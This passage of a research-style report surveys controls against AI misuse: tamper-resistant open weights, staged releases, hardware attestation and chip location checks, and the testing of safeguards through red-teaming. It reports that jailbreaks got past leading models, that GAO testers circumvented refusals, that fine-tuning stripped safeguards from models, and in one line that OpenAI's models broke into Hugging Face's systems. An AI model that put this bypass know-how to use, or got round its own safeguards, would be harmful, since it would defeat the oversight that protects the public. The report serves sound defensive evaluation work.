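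According to Casper and colleagues, researchers often report that a model with one of these defences withstood fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. When outside teams try to break the same kinds of defence, the best ones last for several hundred training steps. Each step usually covers several examples, so the difference in units may explain part of the gap, but outside teams have also overturned some of the original conclusions.

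Researchers can overestimate their own defence without being dishonest, because they have to choose some form of tampering to test and tend to develop the defence with that form in mind. An outsider can try many settings until one breaks the defence, as a misuser would. Researchers also often use different measures of harm. Hossain and colleagues compared the original papers on four well-known defences and found that the papers shared no standard evaluation.

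Developers of downloadable models often publish nothing that would let outsiders compare their controls. Casper's team read the documentation of ten widely downloaded language model families from 2025. They found mentions of selecting training data for safety in six and of tamper-resistant training in none. Only gpt-oss came with a published test of deliberately modified copies. Developers may have done such work without reporting it, but outsiders can't check unreported work.

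### Testing a modified copy before release

To estimate what a skilled misuser could do with gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned copies of the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. In tests, the copies still did worse than o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" capability level in both subjects. This result contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

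Testing the ordinary version would have been misleading, because its refusals could hide abilities that become available once someone removes those refusals. If a modified copy turns out to be too dangerous, the developer has to change what the model can do or not release the weights, because more refusal training won't solve the problem.

The test can still underestimate the risk. It relies on the developer's staff being at least as good at modifying the model as anyone who will try later, which is plausible for OpenAI but less so for a small company. Methods for modifying models also improve after release, while the weights stay available. Casper and colleagues point out that modest extra training, or having a model reason for longer, can raise its performance well above what the developer advertised. A developer therefore needs a margin between the capability of the best modified copy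 and the level it considers dangerous.

### Releasing a model in stages

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 first to a few users and then to everyone. *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026) reported that the company presented the model on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners used it in controlled environments. Z.ai wrote in its documentation that the model's cyber abilities had developed faster than expected, according to *GLM-5.3* (KIberblick, 2026). Moonshot planned a similar delay for Kimi K3.1 Pro. It offered the hosted model on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026).

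An early stage like this gives the developer time to correct obvious faults. Security partners can use the model to find flaws in important software and fix some of them before others get it. But two weeks isn't long for repairing software that millions of people use. Hosted use also reveals little about how the model behaves once someone has removed its refusals, so it can't replace tests on a modified copy. The developer also has to be willing to stop the release, which is harder if it has already announced a date.

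Some intermediate arrangements could last longer. In a split deployment, most of the model runs on the user's computer, while the developer keeps a few of its layers on a server. The model needs the server to generate every token, so the developer could still cut off anyone who misuses it. But this communication slows the model down, and Casper and colleagues say that nobody knows how hard it would be to reconstruct the missing layers of a large model. Another option is to encrypt the weights so that they run only on approved hardware.

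### Licences and tracing copies

Developers usually publish weights under a licence, which may forbid certain uses. GLM-5.3's licence allows people to run the model themselves, fine-tune it and use it commercially. According to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), the licence requires a security review only from organisations with annual revenue above 10 billion dollars that want to offer the model as a service. Reviewing these organisations is reasonable, since a large cloud company serves many users and can screen their requests, but the requirement does not affect a criminal who runs a private copy.

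Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, consider licences hard to enforce. They cite Meta's Llama models, which were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes even though Meta's licence prohibited military use. A licence mainly influences organisations that have something to lose in court. It can also give a sharing platform grounds for removing a modified copy of a model.

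To enforce a licence, someone first has to recognise the model. Casper and colleagues describe three ways to establish a model's provenance, meaning where it came from and how people have changed it:

- A watermark is a deliberate mark, either a faint pattern in the weights or an unusual behaviour that the developer can test for.
- Heritage inference compares the weights of two models to work out whether one descends from the other. It needs no preparation by the developer.
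- Proof of training is a cryptographic record showing how a developer trained a model, for example that it left out a certain kind of data.

Watermarking, model comparison and proof of training are not ready for routine use with large models. Some watermarks disappear after ordinary changes, such as fine-tuning a model or compressing it to run on cheaper hardware. Comparing two models is quick, but mapping how the models on a platform like Hugging Face are related would take millions of comparisons, and current methods can't handle a model made by merging several others. Proof of training requires far too much computing power for a leading model.

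Better tracing would still be useful. People have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and platforms struggle to find the ones that break their rules. But tracing requires access to the model or its answers, so it can't reveal a copy that someone keeps on a private computer.

### How long hosted controls delay a capability

Even if the controls on the best hosted models worked perfectly, someone intent on misuse could wait for an open-weight model to become equally capable. The longest these controls can delay misuse is therefore roughly the time open-weight models take to catch up.

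Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates the lag between open and closed models from scores on a collection of tests. He counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high as the open model to when the open model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November, matched Claude Fable 5.1, which was then 64 days old. By 3 December no better open model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. It grows by a day each day until the next strong open release.

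Other groups use different tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* tracks general ability and cybersecurity. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, compared GLM-5.2 with earlier closed models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the delay before open models can complete tasks as long as those closed models can already complete.

| Estimate by | What it compares | Lag |
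|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Best open model overall, December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | Best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, December 2026 | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average from January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks completed, September 2026 | About 4.4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2's general ability, June 2026 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2's cybersecurity ability, June 2026 | About 4 months |
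| AISI | Cybersecurity, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

For cybersecurity, the controls on a new hosted model can probably keep its abilities from a determined misuser for about four to seven months. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the lag seems to have shortened.

The true lag could be longer than the table suggests. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train towards a public test, even unintentionally. But AISI made no special effort to maximise the open models' performance, so it may have slightly underestimated them. The cybersecurity figures can't be applied to biology, where the lag may be quite different.

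Hardware requirements somewhat delay access for people with little money. KIberblick puts GLM-5.3's minimum requirement at 217 GB and calls it brutal. In August 2025, however, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched the best models from no more than a year earlier. People who can rent a server can run the larger models without waiting for small ones to catch up.

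An open model can also be cheaper to use. AISI had models attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. A full-length run cost about $85 with two older Claude models, but an estimated $46 with the open model GLM-5.2.

Delaying the public release of a capability by even a few months can be valuable if defenders use the time. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders because the model could build sophisticated attacks by itself. Anthropic says these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. GLM-5.3, which Fasano's team considers similarly strong at building complete attacks, became available for download less than five months after the defenders got access to Mythos Preview.

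The head start doesn't help with flaws discovered afterwards, and defenders may have very little time to deal with those. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks after the fixes were public but before users had received them. It did this for six Firefox releases, at a cost of roughly 1,000 dollars each.

### Whether to publish the weights

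AISI lists privacy, adaptability and stability among the benefits of open weights, where stability means that the provider can't change or withdraw a model that users depend on. Some of AISI's own safety research also requires access to the weights.

Mozilla, which campaigns for openness, cites a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language and East African farmers who use a phone to diagnose cassava disease without a signal. These are good reasons to publish small or specialised models, but they don't settle what to do with a model that can attack computer networks.

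Hugging Face's experience provides a better argument for releasing capable models. When OpenAI's models broke into its systems, leading American models could not help investigate because of their safeguards, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2. Z.ai argues more generally that small security teams and volunteers who maintain free software need the same tools as large companies. It claims its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious.

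The main argument against release is that the harm can't be reversed, and some of it has already happened. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

The marginal risk is highest for the first open model with a new dangerous ability, so withholding that model matters most. But a developer that withholds a model can't stop others from releasing similar ones. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous, and they propose shared tiers in which access depends on demonstrated safety.

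Waiting keeps a choice open, since a developer can publish the weights later but can't take them back. That is a strong reason to wait if a few months of testing could resolve the doubt, or if defenders need the time. It is a weaker reason if no test is likely to resolve the doubt, because the developer might then never release the weights. Casper and colleagues don't expect one answer for every model, because releasing some might enable serious misuse even with safeguards, while keeping others closed might hinder open science or concentrate too much power.

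## Tying a model to approved hardware

A developer can let customers run a model on their own machines without publishing its weights. The developer encrypts the weights and gives the key only to a processor that proves its identity and shows which software it is running. Engineers call this proof remote attestation.

Encryption normally protects a file only in storage or in transit. A computer has to decrypt the weights to use them, and whoever controls the computer can then copy them from its memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by having the processor set aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the machine's operating system can't read. Intel builds this feature into server processors, and Nvidia builds it into its GPUs, which run most large models.

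### From key request to running model

Suppose a hospital wants to run a developer's model on its own servers, so that patient records never leave the building.

1. The developer encrypts the weights and keeps the key on its own server. The hospital downloads the encrypted file, which is useless without the key.
2. The hospital starts the developer's approved software in the protected area. The processor calculates a "measurement" of this software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software.
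3. The software asks the developer's server for the key. The server replies with a random number, so that nobody can reuse an old proof.
4. The processor and the GPU each produce a signed report. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes how an Nvidia GPU does this. It includes the random number in its report and signs the report with a key created at start-up. A permanent identity key inside the device signs the start-up key in turn.
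5. The developer's server checks that the signatures lead back to the manufacturers' certificates, that the random number is the one it sent, and that the measurement matches the approved software.
6. If all of this is correct, the server sends the key in a form that only this protected area can open. The software decrypts the weights and loads them into the GPU over an encrypted link.

The approved software must not offer any way to export the weights. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, therefore lists restricted input and output channels alongside attestation and memory encryption.

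The developer can also build a classifier into the approved software. If the hospital removed the classifier, as anyone can with an open-weight model, the measurement would change and the server would withhold the key.

### Between hosting and giving away

This arrangement keeps the hospital's data private and lets the developer keep the weights secret and choose who can run them. The developer can also withdraw the model by refusing to issue more keys, but a copy that is already running has its key. To stop that copy, the approved software would have to request a new key regularly, perhaps every day. The hospital would then lose access to the model whenever the developer's server was unavailable for long.

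The hospital can't examine the weights, and it can fine-tune the model only if the approved software allows this. The developer, in turn, can't see or review the hospital's conversations. A classifier in the protected area could still warn the developer of suspected misuse without revealing the text, much like OpenAI's system for customers who don't want records kept.

Confidential computing need not slow the model much. Asad and Grunseid's *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) compared models on the same machine with it on and off. It reduced output by about 1% to 3% when the software was well configured. With unmodified software, the loss was 30% to 40%, and training on eight GPUs was 10% to 13% slower.

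Encrypting communication causes almost all of the slowdown, since the GPU calculates as fast as it does without the protection. Each command to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer. In an artificial test with about 181 commands per step, each step took 2.4 times as long with the protection on. Bundling the commands together reduced the slowdown to 4%.

### Calculating where a chip can be

A chip that can prove its identity can also help show where it is. So far, the main purpose of checking a chip's location is to enforce US export controls, which restrict sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. Smugglers evade these controls by buying chips for a permitted country and then moving them to a restricted one.

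In a delay-based location check, a trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km per millisecond, and the signal has to go there and back. The chip's greatest possible distance from the landmark is therefore

d = 300 × t / 2 = 150 × t

where d is in kilometres and t is the round trip in milliseconds.

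Suppose a company says its chips are in Singapore, and a landmark there gets a reply after 8 milliseconds. The chip that signed the reply must be within 1,200 km of the landmark, so it can't be in China. Hainan, the nearest large part of China, is nearly 2,000 km away, and a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds.

If the reply takes 20 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 3,000 km away, a range that includes both Singapore and southern China. The chip may have been smuggled, or it may be in Singapore on a slow connection. A slow reply doesn't prove smuggling, because delay can only make a chip seem farther away than it is. A fast reply does clear the owner, since it shows that the chip is nearby.

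The measured delay also includes the time the chip takes to sign its reply. If signing takes 4 of the 8 milliseconds, the chip is within 600 km, but the landmark's operator can subtract those 4 milliseconds only if they know the chip can't sign any faster. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200 km per millisecond and rarely take a straight route, so most chips are much closer than the limit suggests.

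If several landmarks are used, the chip must be in the area where all the circles overlap. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also suggests comparing the delays with past measurements and asking internet providers how their networks are connected. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) still rates the method as relatively imprecise, because it can distinguish Singapore from China but would be much less useful near a border.

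A location check also can't find a chip that is switched off in a warehouse or on a ship. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) therefore recommends using delay checks continuously and sending inspectors when something looks wrong.

A dummy server may fool an inspector, even though it can't sign a reply to a landmark. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme used non-working copies of servers, with real-looking labels and serial numbers, to replace equipment that had already left.

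### Licences and limits on connections

Unlike a location check, which only produces information, a hardware licence could stop a chip from working. The chip would need a digitally signed permit for a set period or amount of computation. When the permit ran out, the chip would slow down or stop until its owner obtained another. A regulator could refuse to renew the permit of a chip that had disappeared, and the smuggled chip would gradually lose its value.

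Another proposal limits how many chips can exchange data at high speed. Training a leading model takes thousands of closely connected chips, while running one takes far fewer. Each chip could therefore have fast connections to a fixed group of others and slow ones to the rest. Owners could run models but would struggle to train a very large one.

Limits on connections between chips would do little against someone who misuses a finished model. Two of Nvidia's B200 chips have enough memory to run the open-weight model GLM-5.3, and undoing a model's safeguards takes little computing. Such limits are better suited to slowing a state or company that wants to train its own dangerous model.

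### What exists and what is still a proposal

| Mechanism | Situation in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Confidential computing with attestation | On sale in Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips and through large cloud companies |
| Location software | In use on more than 100,000 Nvidia GPUs |
| Legal duty to verify where exported chips are | In a US bill that Congress has not yet passed |
| Licences that expire | Proposed |
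| Limits on connecting chips | Proposed |
| A secure processor that enforces several such rules | Proposed |

Nvidia introduced its location software, Fleet Intelligence, in 2025. On 30 November 2026, it announced that it would require "neoclouds" (young companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool. Customers can use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that enforces export controls. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool uses both server data and signal delay. Nvidia has sold millions of data-centre GPUs, so the tool covers only a small share of them, and a smuggler has no reason to install it. Once the tool is compulsory, though, a missing report gives investigators a reason to look into it.

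The US bill is the Chip Security Act. The version that a House committee passed in March gives the Commerce Department up to a year after the law takes effect to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported chips (quoted in Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026). The mechanism could be a periodic inspection. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists company declarations and signal-based location checks as the other main options. The law might therefore not lead to any new control in the chips themselves. Rehman, who has no legal training, points out that "periodic" inspections may be predictable, which would give owners time to move evidence.

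The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him the company could implement them. They didn't put this in writing, and Nvidia hasn't confirmed it. Foster plans a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU.

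The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported on 9 December that the House's final version of the annual defence bill included the Chip Security Act, and that Congress was on track to pass the bill within days.

### Physical access and single points of failure

The owner of a chip can open it, attach equipment to it and take as long as they like. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of cryptography and AI, explains that trusted execution environments are designed to resist attacks by software. They therefore suit a cloud company that wants to reassure its customers better than they suit a developer who distrusts the person holding the machine.

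Sources disagree about whether the chips keep weights encrypted while the model runs. Asad and Grunseid, of the firm Confidential.ai, write that the weights stay encrypted even in GPU memory, but they measured speed and didn't test security. According to *CloakLM* (2026), current Nvidia chips leave the weights unencrypted in that memory and only control which programs can read it, because decrypting the weights at every use would slow the model too much. *CloakLM*'s account is more specific and gives a technical reason, so a developer should plan for unencrypted weights.

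A failure also does more damage in encrypted release than in location checks. Someone who extracts a chip's identity key can have another device answer location checks in its place, and the regulator loses track of that one chip. But once the weights are extracted from a single approved machine, anyone who gets a copy can run the model without its classifier. Encrypted release is therefore much safer with a few trusted customers than with thousands of unknown ones.

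*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* doubts that the H100, an older Nvidia chip, adequately prevents owners from reinstalling outdated built-in software, and suggests that new chips may be needed. Avellar and Grunewald are more optimistic and think delay checks could start within about a year. Both views can be right, because a check that stops ordinary smugglers may still fail against a well-equipped state.

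These schemes also depend on the chip manufacturer. Anyone who stole its signing keys could make a fake chip look genuine, and a mistake in its certificates could lock out honest customers. A developer who accepts chips from several manufacturers doesn't depend on a single company, but a serious flaw in any one manufacturer's chips could then expose the weights.

Like a classifier, even perfect hardware can't reveal a user's purpose. Attestation can establish which chip is running which software, and records can link the chip to a customer, but neither shows what the customer will use the model's answers for. A chip's location also doesn't show where its user is, because someone in another country can rent the chip remotely. To find out what customers use chips for, Avellar and Grunewald consider company records, whose effectiveness they rate as low, and audits of cloud providers, which they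 rate as medium.

### Privacy, sovereignty and security

Companies may not want a manufacturer or a foreign government to know where their data centres are. One reply is that delay checks reveal only a rough area, and Avellar and Grunewald consider them less invasive than inspections. To reveal less, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes having a secure processor measure the delay and report only that the chip is in a permitted area. However, a landmark very close to the chip can reveal its precise location, so the rules would also have to limit where landmarks can be placed.

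Sovereignty is a harder problem for licences. A country whose hospitals and banks depend on American chips may reasonably fear that the United States would refuse to renew their licences during a dispute. Longer licences, or a rule that several countries must agree to a refusal, would reduce this risk, but longer licences would also let smuggled chips run for longer. Location checks are less of a threat to sovereignty because they don't switch chips off, although Nvidia's new requirement still applies only to companies outside the United States. Countries that object strongly enough may buy chips from other suppliers, which these controls wouldn't cover.

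The security objection is that attackers could hijack a mechanism for disabling chips and shut down thousands at once. Supporters can reply that a location check needs only a signed answer, not a way to turn the chip off. That reply doesn't apply to licences, which do need a way to disable the chip. An expiring licence that the chip checks offline would avoid the need for a remote shutdown command, but a flaw in the checking software could still stop every chip that uses it.

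## Testing whether the controls hold

After building controls into a component, a developer still has to find out whether they stop people who are trying to get past them. A sensible plan is to test each control alone, then all of them together, then the complete system under attack by skilled outsiders, and finally the released product for as long as people use it.

### Each control alone

To test a classifier, a developer runs it on requests whose correct labels it knows and measures recall and precision. Recall is the share of harmful requests that the classifier catches, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. To test refusal training, the developer switches the classifiers off and sends requests straight to the model. To test reviews across conversations, staff open accounts, spread an invented project over several days and see whether anyone notices.

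The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing controls individually because this shows developers which ones are weak, so they can fix them early. For example, SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra exposed weak refusals that the classifiers had masked. Developers can also have a language model write varied test requests, which helps them find topics that a control doesn't cover.

A test's result depends heavily on which attacks it includes. In November 2026, AISI published a case study on how the choice of attacks can make a monitor look more reliable than it is. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests on the company's own set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but a model may do worse against jailbreaks that its developer hasn't thought of.

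### All the controls together

Controls that work alone can fail when combined. In Anthropic's early tests, for example, a classifier correctly flagged an answer, but a programming error let more of the text through.

Related failures are a more common worry. Suppose a provider uses a classifier on requests, refusal training and a classifier on answers, and each stops 90% of harmful attempts. If their failures are unrelated, the share of attempts that gets past all three is

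0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

Suppose a provider uses three controls, each of which misses 10% of misuse attempts. If the controls fail independently, one in 1,000 attempts gets past all three. If they all fail on the same inputs, 100 in 1,000 get through, and the provider would be just as safe with only one control.

To find out which is closer to the truth, a tester has to record what each control would do with every attempt, even if another control has already stopped it. In normal operation, attempts that the request classifier blocks never reach the answer classifier, so testers can have the classifiers score exchanges without blocking anything. They also need a version of the model without refusal training, because when the model refuses, the answer classifier has no harmful answer to score.

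The tester can then count how often the failures overlap. The table shows three possible results for 1,000 attempts.

| | Unrelated failures | Partly related failures | Identical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts the request classifier misses | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Of those, attempts the model also fails to refuse | 10 | 40 | 100 |
| Of those, attempts the answer classifier also misses | 1 | 30 | 100 |
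| Share that gets past all three | 0.1% | 3% | 10% |

How often two controls fail on the same attempts is the easiest sign to measure. If the request classifier misses 100 attempts and the two controls fail independently, the model should answer about 10 of them, so 40 answers would be very unlikely to be chance. Directly measuring the share of attempts that succeed takes far more attempts. If the true rate is 0.1%, a test of 1,000 attempts has a 37% chance of finding no successes.

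A developer who finds a large overlap in the attempts that the controls miss should add a control that fails on different ones, because making an existing control stricter may only block more harmless requests. Even if the overlap is small, that result applies only to the attempts tested. Attackers can learn from each refusal and look for the rare input that defeats every control, so the next step is to have skilled people try to do the same.

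### Attacks by skilled outsiders

A developer's own staff know how the system works, which helps them find weaknesses, but the Frontier Model Forum warns that they may share the organisation's blind spots. Developers therefore also hire specialist firms and give selected researchers special access.

In a bug bounty, a developer pays members of the public who report a way past a control. The developer announces in advance which products and harms are included, what a bypass has to achieve and how much it will pay. Staff check each report, and the developer pays only for bypasses that work. A bounty attracts people with many different approaches. However, a bounty that nobody claims is hard to interpret, because the control may be strong or the reward may be too small.

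If testers face tight usage limits that a determined attacker could avoid, the controls will look stronger than they are. Many developers therefore give testers at least as much access as they expect an attacker to have, and sometimes more. This makes developers less likely to overestimate the controls, but they must also vet the testers.

Testers often report how long they took to find the first universal jailbreak. This measure is easy to understand, but it depends on the testers' skill and luck. If they find nothing in 100 hours, they have learned only that similarly skilled testers would probably need longer.

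Another measure is the number of vulnerabilities found per thousand attempts, which Anthropic used to compare its classifier designs. It adjusts for unequal amounts of testing. For example, two vulnerabilities in 10,000 attempts give a rate of 0.2 per thousand, while two in 100,000 give 0.02. If testers make n separate attempts and find nothing, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n. After a thousand failed attempts, the rate could therefore still be as high as 3 per thousand, and this limit applies only to attempts of the same kind.

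### Scoring a harmful answer

All these measures require testers to decide when an answer counts as a success for the attacker. Suppose a pupil asks a chat model to write an essay on *Macbeth* to hand in as their own. The model might agree but give only general study advice, write a good essay on *Hamlet* instead, or write about *Macbeth* too vaguely for any teacher to pass the essay. A tester who only looked for refusals would count all three as successes.

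To avoid this, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of leading models by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, used three automatic graders. Each gives a score from 0 to 1. One scores how fully the answer complies, and another scores whether it addresses the request. The third scores what share of a list of harmful details the answer contains.

To count as a success, an answer had to score at least 0.75 for compliance and relevance and at least 0.5 for harmful details. The last threshold is lower because an answer can be dangerous without containing every harmful detail on the list. Harmless details don't count, so a safe partial answer isn't mistaken for a success.

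The team also labelled 600 answers by hand. The graders wrongly counted only 2.3% of the failed attempts as successes, but they missed 23.6% of the real successes, and 33% of those in biology. Their counts of successes are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

Experienced red-teamers labelled the answers, but they were not specialists in the subjects. They judged whether an answer was specific enough for a specialist to assess, not whether it would work. A developer can estimate the real danger more accurately by asking an equally capable model without controls the same questions and having specialists compare the answers. If the jailbroken model's answers are much less useful than the unprotected model's, the controls are still reducing the harm.

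### What AISI found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested leading developers' controls since 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes tests of two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier system and over 7 hours in the later one, a roughly 40-fold increase.

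This is real progress, but the comparison rests on only two tests. The earlier system took 10 minutes to break because a publicly known jailbreak worked on it, whereas the later system required a new one. AISI expects a novice would take far longer than its expert to develop a similar jailbreak.

AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. The jailbroken systems reliably produced forbidden information, with accuracy close to that of a similarly capable model without controls.

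Protection was also much weaker outside biology. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's work, Davies (2025) compared times for the same model and for different providers' models.

| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes (earlier) | Over 7 hours (later) |
| One model, different kinds of harmful request | About 10 minutes (other harms) | About 5 hours (biology) |
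| Recent models from different providers, biological misuse | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

Davies calls time a rough metric, so these figures are approximate, but the differences are too large to ignore. A company can truthfully report that experts need hours to jailbreak its model on biology, even if the same model can be jailbroken in minutes on another topic. AISI found that even within one category, some systems answered certain harmful requests without any jailbreak.

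The differences come mostly from how much effort companies put into their controls. AISI compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attack in a public competition, and capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Developers therefore can't expect a model to resist attacks just because it is more capable. A more capable model can even be harder to protect, for example if a user writes to it in a language that it can process but the weaker model monitoring it can't.

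### Newer results

Attackers have improved too. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

In July 2026, Timm and colleagues compared leading models under almost identical conditions. They combined known jailbreak components at random to make 1,000 candidate jailbreaks, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. They counted a candidate as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber.

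| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert candidates | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

Expertise made a large difference. About 6% of the random candidates were universal for Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the expert's. These rates can't be compared with the rates Anthropic reported for its classifiers, which were far below one vulnerability per thousand attempts. Anthropic counted individual attempts, while each FAR.AI candidate was a complete strategy that the team could try on many requests.

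The costs apply to an attacker who uses FAR.AI's tools. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, explains that the costs measure how hard a jailbreak is to find, not what anyone would pay for one. A strong control on one company's model prevents less misuse if an attacker can break another company's equally capable model for $58.

Finding no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is a good result, but it doesn't establish that none exist. The components could form more than 100 million combinations, so 1,000 random candidates could easily miss a rare one that works. The strict grading may also have hidden some. If the graders' misses were spread evenly, a biology jailbreak that worked on every request would score only about 67%, below the 75% threshold. The misses can't be quite that even, since the team found ten universal jailbreaks in biology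 for the older Grok 4.3.

A more important limit is that the team left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies, because these would have cost too much to run at this scale. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) included them in its tests, which covered 7,826 harmful requests. Three models voted on whether each apparent success was real. Both Anthropic models resisted most attacks. Fixed disguises hardly ever worked, and most successes came from adaptive attacks. FAR.AI had also found no universal jailbreak for Opus 4.8. A model can therefore pass a test of fixed attacks and still have weaknesses that a persistent person could find.

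GPT-5.6 Sol's results also show why a developer needs to test both individual controls and the whole system. The model refused only 59% of the requests in OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak test, yet FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for the complete system. The two tests used different attacks, but the classifiers around the model probably account for part of the difference.

### From test results to a release decision

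A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It states a claim, for example that releasing a model won't significantly increase the risk of a biological attack, and links it to the evidence and assumptions behind it. A reader can find a weak step in this argument more easily than in a long list of test results.

For misuse, the argument has to turn the effort that red-teamers needed into an estimate of how many attackers it would put off, as in the example safety case by Clymer and colleagues. In a very simple version, the number of people who succeed each year is

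N × s × (1 − d)

where N is the number of people who would try, s is the share who would persist long enough to find a bypass, and d is the share of those whom the provider would catch first.

Suppose 1,000 people a year would try, 5% would persist and the provider would catch half of those, so 25 would succeed. Now suppose someone publishes a bypass that works for 90% of those who try, and the provider still catches half of them. If the provider never repaired the control, 450 people a year would succeed. If it repaired the control within four days, or about 1% of the year, about 29 would succeed. If the repair took three months, about 131 would.

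In this example, the speed of repair matters more than a moderate improvement in the control. Developers can find which numbers affect the result most by changing one at a time, which is called sensitivity analysis. The red-team results mainly inform s. The other numbers, and much of s, come from experts' estimates of who the attackers are and how patient they would be. A precise-looking result can therefore rest on guesses, and developers should state in the safety case which guesses matter most.

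The Frontier Model Forum describes how its members use such evidence. They first assess whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, such as being able to help substantially with a biological weapon. If it has, they add controls, test them and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In its report on the controls for Claude 4, Anthropic explained why it considered that risk low enough and listed requirements that had to remain in place for the controls to keep working.

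In September 2026, OpenAI concluded that its controls on GPT-6 Astra reduced the risk of severe harm enough to release the model. It was the first model the company had placed at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI judged that, with the right tools, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The company had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened and tested the controls.

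At release, OpenAI planned to let only a small group of testers use the most advanced cybersecurity abilities, with verified defenders following later. It also expected the controls to disrupt more legitimate work at launch than it ultimately wanted. These precautions are reasonable when the evidence is uncertain, but OpenAI itself set the threshold, ran many of the tests and judged the results.

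### Covert tests after release

Controls can weaken after release as people find new ways around them. Providers therefore track how well their classifiers perform, how sophisticated attacks have become and how often interventions succeed. Outsiders can also test the product in the form ordinary customers use.

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates the federal government on behalf of Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. *Artificial Intelligence*, GAO's report released to the public in November, describes the tests. In less than 12 hours, each platform produced a feasible plan for an attack. The requests triggered safeguards in every case, such as refusals, removal of information or suspension of accounts, but GAO's testers circumvented them with common techniques. GAO used research, surveillance and interviews with experts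 to check that the plans were viable.

In these tests, the platforms' safeguards gave warnings but didn't stop the testers from finishing. A provider that counted only how often its controls reacted would have recorded these cases as successes.

The tests don't show how much the platforms would add to a real attacker's abilities. The information was already public, and GAO says the platforms combined it within hours instead of weeks or months. The time saved could matter to an impatient or unskilled person. A trial that gave the same task to people with and without AI would measure the added ability more directly.

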